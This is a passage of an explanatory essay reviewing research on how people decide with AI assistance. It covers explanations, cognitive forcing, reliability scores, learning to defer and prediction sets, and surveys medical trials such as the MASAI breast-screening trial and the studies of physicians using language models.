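The contrast suggests that conversation helps people use an AI that is often wrong. But the two sets of experiments also differed in their questions, participants and AI systems, and these differences may explain part of the contrast. A direct test would give everyone the same questions and model, but let only some people reply to the model.

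The conversations also showed that some people are better than others at working with AI, and that they are not always the people who do best alone. Riedl and Weidmann estimated each person's ability separately for working alone and working with AI. The highest correlation they found between the two was 0.64. Even at the upper end of its plausible range, that correlation would leave 38% of the variation in ability with AI unexplained by ability alone. People whose messages showed more awareness of what information the model had and what they still needed to give it got better results with it, but were no better at solving problems alone. An office that chooses its reviewers by testing them without the system may therefore overlook some of the people who would use it best.

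## Can a better-designed process close the gap?

An office can look for reviewers who work well with an AI system, or it can change how the person and the system work together. The system could give reasons for its answer, or withhold it until the caseworker has formed her own view. It could show her how reliable it is on files like this one, decide some files without her, or offer her a short list of options. Its developers could train it to suit her. With the AI that scores 85, someone who made ideal use of the same files would score 89. A design that only helps the caseworker use what is already in front of her can therefore beat the AI by 4 points at most.

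### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

Researchers originally hoped that explanations would help people notice when an AI's reasons were bad. Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, using law school questions and customer reviews. In one task, people judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. Alone, they were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI gave 88%, which was not significantly different, and highlights chosen by an expert did no better.

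On the beer reviews and the law school questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Highlighting evidence for the opposite answer whenever the AI was unsure made people agree with its unsure answers less often, but it didn't improve their final accuracy. People who reject a doubtful answer still have to find a better one.

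Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest a reason for such results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. People weigh the effort of checking an answer against the benefit of getting it right, and in most earlier experiments, reading the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. The researchers therefore used mazes, where they could vary these two kinds of effort separately. An AI that was right 80% of the time suggested an exit, and some participants also saw its path highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

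In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it reduced over-reliance and made people more accurate, because following a line is much easier than solving a maze of that size. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help in the medium mazes, since people had to trace them square by square. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them more money.

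The caseworker needs ten minutes to read a file properly. An explanation such as "recent change of address" saves her no time, because it doesn't show whether the claimant has undeclared income. A link to the line of a bank statement that shows a second salary might take her one minute to check, so she could check 200 recommendations in three hours and 20 minutes. But she would check only the evidence the system had found. If it had missed a hospital letter, the decision could still be wrong even though the bank statement was accurate.

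*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations are useful only to the extent that they help people verify the AI's answer, and that in most tasks no explanation makes this easy. That may be too pessimistic about experts. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists averaged 79.9% accuracy with plain AI advice and 82.7% when the AI also gave explanations, with melanomas and harmless lesions weighted equally. With the explanations, 34 of the dermatologists improved and 20 got worse.

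The skin-diagnosis study that Columbia DBMI describes had similar results. Explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, while physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong. If those figures are percentage points, lay people gained overall only if the AI was right more than about 62% of the time (21/34). Orson Xu, who led the study, thinks experts can check an explanation against what they already know, whereas novices treat it as part of the evidence.

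### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means making people think before they see or accept the AI's answer. The idea comes from medicine, where hospitals use checklists and diagnostic time-outs to interrupt hasty judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing them. The table shows how often people chose the right ingredient.

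| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Meals the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled people's accuracy when the AI was wrong, although they still did much worse than people with no AI. Overall accuracy rose by almost nothing. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on the other three quarters from about 72% to 67%. People had become more sceptical of good advice as well as bad, and on this part of the task the AI alone would have beaten every group. When the AI was wrong, participants also tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least, which is a problem for employers who want staff to keep using them.

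Results were less encouraging in a test where the AI broke down. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 48 physicians, 18 of whom were in their final year of medical school. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then made it fail in stages. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the second ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong. Half the physicians saw the AI's answer before giving their own, while the other half answered first and could change their answer after seeing the AI's.

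Average accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. Physicians who judged first gave initial answers that were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, so the recordings had not become harder. But these physicians then changed some correct answers to match the AI. On the last ten recordings, they finished at 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With 24 people in each group, this 13-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points, so it is only weak evidence that judging first did harm, but it gives no sign that judging first helped.

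The physicians had a fairly good reason to change their answers. Suppose a physician is right 75% of the time, believes the AI is right 96% of the time, and assumes that her mistakes and the AI's are independent. The chance that only the AI is right is 0.96 × 0.25 = 0.24, and the chance that only she is right is 0.75 × 0.04 = 0.03, so when they disagree, the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the AI. Forming her own view first doesn't give her a reason to prefer it. She would have to discover that the 96% figure was no longer true, apparently without being told which answers were correct. Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when the researchers asked whether anything had changed.

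A hospital could have noticed much sooner by testing the system each week on ten recordings with known diagnoses. A system that was really 96% accurate would get six or fewer right less than once in 2,000 weeks. Schlicker and colleagues also suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions.

The experiment was small, and all the physicians saw the same rapid decline in the same order. Real faults may be subtler or come and go. The experiment also doesn't show whether judging first helps when the AI works normally. According to Columbia DBMI, clinicians in the skin-diagnosis study deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. Judging first might reduce that deference without helping anyone recognise a broken system.

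### Telling people how reliable this answer is

The 96% figure was also the same for every recording, so it could not help a physician tell a good answer from a bad one. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) compared this kind of overall accuracy figure with more specific information. They asked 272 people to judge whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000, based on facts such as age, education and working hours. The AI was right on 80% of these cases. Everyone had ten practice cases first and received outcome feedback throughout.

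| What participants saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| Its answer and its overall accuracy | 79.6% |
| Its answer and its confidence in that answer | 82.5% |
| Its answer, its overall accuracy and its accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

The researchers trained a second model on the AI's mistakes to calculate its accuracy on similar people. This second model sorted people into groups, and the screen showed how often the AI had been right about others in the same group. Only the participants who saw one of the two case-by-case figures did significantly better than those with no AI.

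The gains were small. The spread of the scores suggests that the confidence group's 2.5-point lead over the AI is only just distinguishable from chance, and that the similar-people group's 1.5-point lead is not. The researchers recruited the participants without an AI separately, so the comparison with them was not fully randomised.

A reliability figure can mislead people. The AI was wrong in eight of the 40 cases, and the researchers chose these eight so that four came with a low figure and four with a high one. Compared with seeing the AI's answer alone, seeing a low figure cut the odds of following a wrong answer by 40–45%. A high figure nearly doubled those odds when it showed the AI's accuracy on similar people, and nearly tripled them when it showed the AI's confidence.

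*Beyond Confidence Scores* (2026), in which several of the same researchers apply the study to medicine, describes showing the AI's accuracy on similar cases as especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident. The original study's results don't support this. In those cases, people who saw that accuracy figure followed the AI more than people who had no reliability information. They followed it less than people who saw the AI's confidence, but the difference wasn't significant.

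Doctors might still be better off with this kind of information than with explanations. In *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations*, Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026) propose giving them calibrated confidence scores, similar reference cases, and alerts when a patient is unlike those in the training data. The alerts could help when the AI is wrongly confident about an unusual patient. But a figure calculated from past performance would not have revealed that the heart-sound system was failing, because the figure would have stayed high after the system broke down.

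### Sending each case to the better decision-maker

Better reliability information still leaves the caseworker to choose between her answer and the AI's. Deferral removes that choice by sending each file to only one of them. Let A be the expected harm if the AI decides a particular file, and P the expected harm if the person does. The total harm is the sum over all the files, so the office minimises it by choosing the smaller of A and P for each one. If the person's time has a cost c, the AI should pass the file on when

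P + c < A.

Suppose the office considers wrongly stopping a payment ten times as harmful as wrongly continuing one. On files that involve a hospital stay, the AI wrongly stops 6 payments per 100 and wrongly continues 20. That is 6 × 10 + 20 = 80 units of harm, or 0.80 per file. The caseworker wrongly stops 2 and wrongly continues 10, or 0.30 per file. The table shows the same calculation for a day's 200 files.

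| Kind of file | Files | AI's mistakes per 100 (stopped, continued) | Caseworker's mistakes per 100 (stopped, continued) | AI's harm per file | Caseworker's harm per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 150 | 1, 2 | 1, 10 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| Hospital stay | 30 | 6, 20 | 2, 10 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Foreign income | 20 | 5, 40 | 8, 30 | 0.90 | 1.10 |

The AI alone would cause 60 units of harm a day, and the caseworker would cause 61 even if she had time to read every file. If the AI passes on only the hospital files, the total harm is 45, and she has 30 files to read, which takes her five hours.

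Sending the foreign-income files to the caseworker would add 4 units of harm a day. She makes fewer mistakes on them than the AI, 38 in 100 against 45, but more of hers are serious. Sending her the AI's hardest cases first would mean starting with these files, because the AI does worst on them. This is why the rule compares the two parties' expected harm.

Real files don't arrive sorted into kinds, so a model has to learn from past cases which ones to pass on. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel set out one method in *Predict Responsibly* (2018). Their model gives each case a prediction and a probability s of passing it to a person. During training, its loss on each case is

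(1 − s) × the model's loss + s × the person's loss,

with an optional charge for the person's time. Reducing the total moves cases towards whichever party handles them better. It also lets the model concentrate on the cases it will keep, instead of learning to predict cases that a person will decide anyway.

In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag treat "pass to a person" as one more answer the model can give. For each past file, training raises the score of the correct answer and, if the caseworker was right, also raises the score of "pass". Suppose that for one kind of file, "stop" was correct 70% of the time and "continue" 30%, and the caseworker was right 80% of the time. With enough data, the three scores settle in the ratio 70:30:80, or about 39%, 17% and 44%. "Pass" has the highest score, so the caseworker gets these files.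 For this simple version, which counts all mistakes equally, Mozannar and Sontag proved that with enough data and a flexible enough model, training leads the model to pass a file to the person exactly when the person is more likely to be right than the model's own best answer.

Both papers relied heavily on simulated decision-makers, and an office would need three things that are easy to supply in a simulation. The first is a record of what its staff decided on many files of every kind, along with the right answers. The second is staff performance that stays the same when the workload changes. A caseworker who used to skim 200 mixed files a day may do better with 30 hospital files and ten minutes for each, or she may tire of seeing only difficult cases. The third is spare staff time. If an epidemic raised the number of hospital files to 60, she could read only 45, and the office would have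 to choose those where she was likely to improve most on the AI.

The evidence behind deferral also goes out of date. Once the AI decides all the ordinary files, nobody finds out whether the caseworker would now handle them better. The office should therefore send her a few at random, which would also give it a chance of noticing a malfunction. The AI decides the remaining files without human involvement, so claimants need the legal safeguards that apply to solely automated decisions.

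### Offering a short list

A system can also narrow the options to a list and leave the person to choose, which is level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The list is called a prediction set, and a method called conformal prediction determines its length. Suppose an AI identifies animals in photographs. Its developers test it on 99 photographs with known answers and find that it gave the right animal a probability of at least 15% in 90 of them. For a new photograph, the AI then lists every animal to which it gives at least 15%. If it gives "dog" 50%, "wolf" 30% and "fox" 10%, the list is dog and wolf. A clear photograph may produce a list of one. As long as new photographs resemble the old ones, the list will include the right animal at least 90% of the time on average.

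If people have to choose from the list, they can be right only when it includes the right answer and they pick it. Suppose a long list includes the right answer 99% of the time, and people pick it in 82% of those cases. They are then right 81% of the time overall. A medium list might include it 95% of the time and make the choice easier, so that people pick it in 90% of those cases and are right 85.5% of the time overall. With a very short list, the two figures might be 85% and 96%, so people would be right about 82% of the time. Developers can look for the best length by experiment, and nobody has to judge from case to case how far to trust the AI.

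Eleni Straitouri and Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez tested such lists with 2,751 people in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2024), using the distorted photographs from Steyvers and colleagues' study. People did better when they had to choose from the list than when they could also give an answer outside it. This is a problem for anyone who wants the person to have final authority, because the stricter design prevents people from choosing an answer the AI has ruled out.

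The 90% guarantee is also only an average. A diagnostic program could include the right disease for 95% of younger patients and 75% of older ones and still meet it. Lists also add little to a yes-or-no decision. If the list contains only "stop", the AI has in effect decided, and if it contains both "stop" and "continue", the caseworker has to decide without its help. She is therefore left with the cases the AI is unsure about, whether or not she is any better at them.

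### Training an AI to suit its user

Hemmer and colleagues trained an image classifier to do well on pictures people find hard, and it was a better partner than an ordinary classifier of equal accuracy. But Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) argue in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* that an AI trained this way may do badly where people are strong, and that if it contradicts them when they feel sure, they may stop trusting it and ignore it when they need it.

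In their model, people keep their own answer when they are confident. When they are unsure, they follow the AI with a probability equal to how often it agrees with them on the cases where they are confident. Suppose people are right on 55% of the cases that leave them unsure. One AI is right on 85% of those cases but agrees with people on only half of their confident cases. They therefore follow it half the time, and their accuracy on the unsure cases is 0.5 × 85% + 0.5 × 55% = 70%. Another AI agrees with people on 95% of their confident cases but is right on only 60% of the unsure ones. They nearly always follow it, and their accuracy on the unsure cases is about 60%. The three researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, no single AI can be the best possible both at agreeing with people when they are confident and at correcting them when they are unsure.

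They therefore train one model to agree with people when people are confident and another to be right when people are unsure, then show the answer from whichever model is more confident. The table gives the results on photographs of everyday objects and dog breeds, where people alone were right 65.1% of the time.

| How the developers trained the AI | AI alone | Person with the AI |
|---|---|---|
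| For its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| To agree with confident people | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| To be right where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| As a compromise between agreeing and correcting | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| As two models, showing the more confident | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The paper reports a relative gain of up to 9% over the AI trained for its own accuracy, which is a rise of 6 percentage points, from 69.1% to 75.1%. The people in the last column are also simulated. The researchers used 4,644 human judgements of 500 images to estimate how people would answer, but nobody in the experiment saw the AI's advice. The researchers assumed that people lose trust in an AI that contradicts them, so the results show what would follow from that assumption but can't confirm it.

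The two-model system fails the higher standard. Alone, it was right 82.6% of the time, 7.5 percentage points more often than people were with its advice. Showing people an answer chosen because it agrees with them is also risky. A caseworker who is confident and wrong would see the AI confirm her mistake, and she would have good reason to distrust the system if she found out why.

### How good the evidence is

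Case-by-case reliability figures and prediction sets have the best direct evidence, because real people made better decisions with them. But those people were volunteers judging incomes and photographs, and the reliability figures helped only a little. Explanations have a more mixed record, though the maze experiments offer a way to predict when they will work. Before buying a system, a hospital or welfare office could compare how long its staff take to check an explained answer with how long they take to do the case from scratch.

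The evidence for cognitive forcing is weaker. The technique reduced over-reliance in the meal experiment but didn't raise overall accuracy, and it failed when the heart-sound system broke down. The evidence for training an AI to agree with its user so far comes from simulations.

Deferral is harder to rank. Its reasoning is the soundest, because it doesn't depend on people knowing when to trust the AI, but the research that developed it provides little evidence of how real staff would perform. It is also the easiest to try out safely. An office with good records can use old files to calculate what the rule would have saved before any claimant is affected, and breast-screening programmes have already used related rules with real patients.

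## What trials in medicine show

Medicine has more trials of joint decisions than any other field, and they cover different arrangements. In some, an AI gives a prediction and the doctor decides. In breast screening, an AI may determine how many radiologists look at each scan. More recently, researchers have studied doctors who consult a language model. A result for one arrangement is weak evidence about the others. For example, using an AI to sort scans can save work without requiring a radiologist to judge when the AI is right.

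### Radiologists with an AI adviser

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) describes an unusually detailed experiment on AI advice. The researchers recruited 227 professional radiologists, mostly through companies that read scans remotely for US healthcare providers, to read chest X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists estimated the chance of each abnormality and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. The main results cover two broad groups, cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and the middle of the chest.

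The experiment had radiologists read X-rays with the AI's probability for each abnormality, with the patient's history (the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), with both or with neither. The AI was trained on about 224,000 X-rays but used no histories, so radiologists who saw the history had information the AI lacked. In two parts of the experiment, 68 radiologists read the same patients' X-rays with and without the AI, which let the researchers see how it changed a radiologist's assessment of the same patient.

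Most of these abnormalities have no definitive test, so the researchers took the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists as the right answer. This standard is sensible, but the five could make the same mistake.

By this standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the patient's history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%. Seeing the AI's predictions did not reduce it significantly, and reading took about 4% longer. The predictions did influence the radiologists, reducing the average gap between their estimates and the AI's by 18%. They made radiologists more accurate when the AI predicted with high confidence that nothing was wrong, but less accurate when its prediction was uncertain. Radiologists who were unsure themselves also became more accurate, while those who had been confident that the patient was healthy became less accurate.

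To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how the radiologists combined the two sources of evidence:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds).

The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor by which it should multiply the odds. A perfect reasoner would have b = d = 1 and would measure that strength after allowing for what she had already seen in the X-ray. The radiologists had d = 0.88 and b = 0.26, so they gave the AI far too little weight. This mistake alone could not have made them worse, because moving too little in the right direction still helps. They did worse because they also double-counted evidence from the X-ray, like the person in the model by Amin and colleagues.

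Suppose that 10% of patients have an abnormality, and that a radiologist estimates one patient's chance at 50% while the AI estimates it at 30%. Because 30% is well above 10%, the AI's estimate on its own is evidence of an abnormality and multiplies the odds by 3.9. With the weights above, the radiologist raises her estimate from 50% to 59%. But an X-ray that leads a radiologist to estimate 50% would usually lead the AI to a high estimate too. An AI estimate of only 30% may therefore be weak evidence against an abnormality, in which case she should have lowered her estimate. In 22.5% of the assessments, the radiologists' way of combining the AI's estimate with their own and the correct way moved the estimate in opposite directions, and in those cases the AI's advice made the radiologists less accurate on average.

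Agarwal and colleagues then calculated who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction. They priced a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and inferred from the radiologists' own choices that a false alarm was about half as bad as a miss. When the AI predicted with high confidence that nothing was wrong, its advice helped the radiologist, but the AI did even better alone. Radiologists did better without seeing the AI's prediction when it was uncertain. Few cases were therefore best decided by the two together. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should decide almost all cases if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists should be involved in 51% of cases, mostly without the AI's advice.

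This is a good argument for deferral, but it depends on how these radiologists used this AI. The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its predictions with a radiologist's judgment would have been more accurate than 86% of them, so combining the two could have improved accuracy. If radiologists could learn to combine them correctly, the same calculation would assign many more cases to radiologists working with the AI. Nobody has tried the proposed division of work in this setting, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists may read a case differently if they know the AI has passed it to them.

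### One reader or two

Swedish breast screening normally has two radiologists read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI could make most second readings unnecessary. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the usual double reading or to screening with AI support. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, so the AI never cleared a woman by itself. The radiologists also saw the score and, for scores of 8 or higher, marks on the suspicious areas.

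The first five rows of the table come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025). The last three come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

| | AI support | Two radiologists |
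|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women not recalled | 98.5% | 98.5% |

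With AI support, radiologists found 29% more cancers from 44% fewer readings, and recalled almost the same number of healthy women. The main test was the rate of interval cancers, which include cancers that radiologists missed. Doctors diagnose these after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last screening. The rate was 12% lower with AI support, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if they could rule out an increase of 20% or more, and the result narrowly met that standard. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves breast cancer screening* (2026) credits AI-assisted screening with "a 12% reduction", but the trial supports only the weaker claim that AI support is unlikely to be much worse.

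The extra cancers are also hard to interpret. Radiologists with AI support found 76 more at screening, but the rates imply only about 11 fewer interval cancers (82 against 93). Most of the other 65 or so would presumably have stayed hidden until at least the next round of screening. Finding them early is valuable if they would have grown, but some might never have harmed anyone. Of the 76, 23 were in situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue, though about half of those were high-grade. All 76 count as successes in the rise in sensitivity from 73.8% to 80.5%. Results from later screening rounds would show how many of them mattered.

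MASAI is strong evidence that a screening programme can use AI to save a lot of radiologists' time without finding fewer cancers. It does not test complementarity, because the comparison group's scans were read by two people without AI, and no group's scans were read by AI alone. No group had only the AI's sorting or only its marks, so it is unclear which produced the gain. According to Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the researchers acknowledged as a limitation that all the mammography equipment came from one manufacturer.

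The German PRAIM study was larger but gives weaker evidence. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 463,094 women at 12 screening sites, 260,739 of whom had AI-supported screening. Two radiologists still read each scan. According to Healthcare in Europe's *Mammography screening enhanced by AI*, if a radiologist judged a scan normal but the AI flagged it as suspicious, a "safety net" highlighted the area for another look. Screening with AI support detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, a rate 17.6% higher than without it (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%).

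The 119 radiologists chose when to use the AI, which could make detection rates differ between the groups even if the AI had no effect. For example, suppose 10,000 of 100,000 women have scans that look worrying at first glance. There are 300 cancers among those 10,000 women and 270 among the rest, and radiologists find them all with or without the AI. If they use the AI on 60% of the worrying scans and half of the others, the AI group has 315 cancers among 51,000 women, or 6.2 per 1,000. The other group has 255 among 49,000, or 5.2 per 1,000. The AI then appears to raise detection by 19%, although it has found no extra cancers. Researchers can adjust for differences they have measured, but not for a radiologist's unrecorded hunch. Random assignment, as in MASAI, makes the groups alike in both measured and unmeasured characteristics.

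PRAIM is still useful because it covers ordinary screening by many radiologists and its result agrees with MASAI's. CancerNetwork's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Leads to Increased Breast Cancer Detection Rate* quotes the researchers as saying that interval cancers still need to be followed up.

### Doctors with a language model

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial, run at the end of 2023, that drew attention to doctors' use of language models. Fifty US physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their normal reference sources, and the rest had only those sources. For each case, physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, their final diagnosis and the next steps. Graders scored the answers without knowing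 which group they came from.

Physicians had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The adjusted difference of 2 percentage points was not significant (confidence interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, so the physicians with access to it gained little from a tool that scored higher than they did.

That comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4, whereas the physicians wrote their own, so GPT-4 working alone had the benefit of a skilled user. Its score also came from only three attempts at the six cases, and its estimated lead of 16 points over the unaided physicians could plausibly be anything from 2 to 30. Goh and colleagues suggested that training physicians to prompt the model might help. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that the trial tested none of the proposed explanations, which also include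 physicians holding on to their first impressions. In every such trial, somebody has already questioned and examined the patient and written down what matters, so a good score on the summary does not show that a model could do the whole job.

Later trials have been more favourable to the combination. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026) describes a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients in five written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher (2.7 to 10.2), but took about two minutes longer per case.

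A 2025 trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, changed how the doctor and the model worked together. The 70 clinicians and a customised GPT system each made their own diagnosis. The system then summarised where the two agreed and disagreed, and commented on each view. Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave its opinion second, compared with 75% for those using traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, though its lead over the pairs was not statistically significant. The trial is clear evidence that clinicians did better with the AI than without it, but it does not show complementarity, because the pairs did not outperform the AI alone.

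One small trial did report complementarity. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (2026), 68 students diagnosed three written cases, with or without ChatGPT-4o. Students with the model named the right disease first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without it, and also did better than the model alone. Students had much to gain from help in a specialist field. But three cases give a very weak measure of the model's own accuracy, since each counts for a third of its score.

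The pooled results of these experiments are still largely inconclusive. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten peer-reviewed ones that qualified. Only two could contribute to the average for combined scores on diagnosis and management, which was 4.9 percentage points higher with a model's help. In a new setting, the difference could plausibly range from 32 points lower to 41 points higher. In studies that also tested the AI alone, the human and AI together did not always do better than the AI. Most of these trials used models that are now old, and a current model alone would probably be harder to beat.

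### Real patients in Kenya

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) covers 39,849 patient visits to 15 clinics run by Penda Health in Kenya, where some of the 106 clinicians had a language model to support their decisions. Those with the model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The model prevented about one diagnostic error in every 18 visits. Because the study used real patients rather than written cases, it could also measure whether they got better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the model said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

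A randomised trial then made patients' health the main outcome. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026) reports on 9,691 patients at 16 Kenyan facilities. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care, to use the electronic record with or without a language model. Experts judged whether treatment had failed within 14 days. It failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the model and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the model, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. Because that interval includes no effect and the adjustment reversed the direction of the difference, the result is weak evidence that the model helped. The reviewers found no sign that the model had harmed anyone.

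The two Kenyan results are compatible. Treatment rarely failed in either group, so most patients would have been fine even if a clinician made a mistake, and a model that prevents mistakes can prevent only a few failures. If the model reduced failures by 16%, as it did diagnostic errors in the earlier study, the failure rate would fall from 2% to about 1.7%. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 28,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting this, and more because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. The Kenyan trial had fewer than 5,000 in each group, so although it makes a large benefit unlikely, it does not rule out a modest one.

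Neither study tested the model alone. A clinic that is short of doctors may care more about whether its clinical officers improve than whether they outperform the model, especially since the model can't examine a child or give an injection.

### Which comparisons the studies make

Few studies in medicine measure what happens to patients. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025. Most measured only the decision, in terms of accuracy, time or agreement. Of the 26 studies on choosing or planning treatment, only four used clinical outcomes, such as asthma attacks, complications or deaths, as the measure of success.

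The review classed 121 of the 140 studies (86%) as positive. Strong and colleagues warn against treating this as an estimate of how well the combination works, because a study could count as positive if doctors worked faster or simply liked the system. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared people with and without AI, only 36 also reported how the AI did alone. The other 31 could not establish whether the combination did better than both people alone and AI alone. Where researchers have made this full comparison, such complementarity is uncommon. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes a synthesis of 52 clinical studies by Liu and colleagues, in which AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but the pair beat both baselines less often than expected.

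The main studies described above divide as follows.

| Study | Comparison without AI | Gain over that comparison | Complementarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal and colleagues | Radiologists | None on average | Tested, not found |
| MASAI | Two radiologists | More cancers found, fewer readings | Not tested |
| PRAIM | Two radiologists, not randomised | More cancers found | Not tested |
| Goh and colleagues | Physicians | Not significant | Tested, not found |
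| *From Tool to Teammate* | Clinicians | 7 to 10 points | Tested, not found |
| Rheumatology trial | Medical students | 45 points | Reported, on three cases |
| Kenyan randomised trial | Clinical officers | Not significant | Not tested |

None of the studies with real patients reported a result for the AI alone; only those using old or written cases did. This is understandable, since letting an AI treat patients by itself raises ethical and legal problems. But a hospital can't learn from the studies in the table whether its patients would be better off with a clinician and an AI together than with the AI alone.

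### What a decisive trial would need

*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* argues for comparing AI tools alone, people alone and people with the tools, and for measuring the effect on patients where relevant. A hospital could do much of this without letting the AI treat anyone. It would randomly assign patients to clinicians with or without the AI and, in the group without it, record the AI's answer for every patient but show it to nobody. This would measure the accuracy of all three on similar patients. To learn what happens to patients when the AI decides alone, the hospital would have to let it make some low-risk decisions, such as clearing the scans with the lowest scores.

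Trials should also include a group that tests the kind of deferral Agarwal and colleagues propose. Without that group, a trial might show that the AI's advice fails but not whether the hospital could use the same AI better.

The trial would also have to establish the correct diagnosis for patients whom nobody treated or recalled. MASAI did this by counting interval cancers. If a hospital checked only the flagged cases, it would not find the cases that both the clinician and the AI had missed.

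A trial must be very large to detect a small difference between the AI alone and a doctor using it. If the AI alone is right 90% of the time and the doctor with AI 92%, the trial needs about 3,200 independent cases in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and far more if it measures a rare outcome such as death. Trials with 50 or 70 doctors can detect large gains over unaided doctors, but not a small gain over a good model.

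Such a trial would also have to last long enough for clinicians to learn how the system behaves, or to lose some of their own skills, which is a worry in colonoscopy. The system is likely to change in that time. MASAI, for example, enrolled its first women in 2021 and published its interval cancer results in 2026. A hospital could therefore keep the trial groups in place, replace the AI when a better version appears, and analyse each version separately.

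## What happened in courts, child welfare and hiring

It is hard to know how often judges detain people needlessly before trial. A hospital that doubts a diagnosis can usually do another test, but a court can't find out what a jailed defendant would have done if a judge had released him. He might have committed another crime, or he might have come back for his trial without causing trouble.

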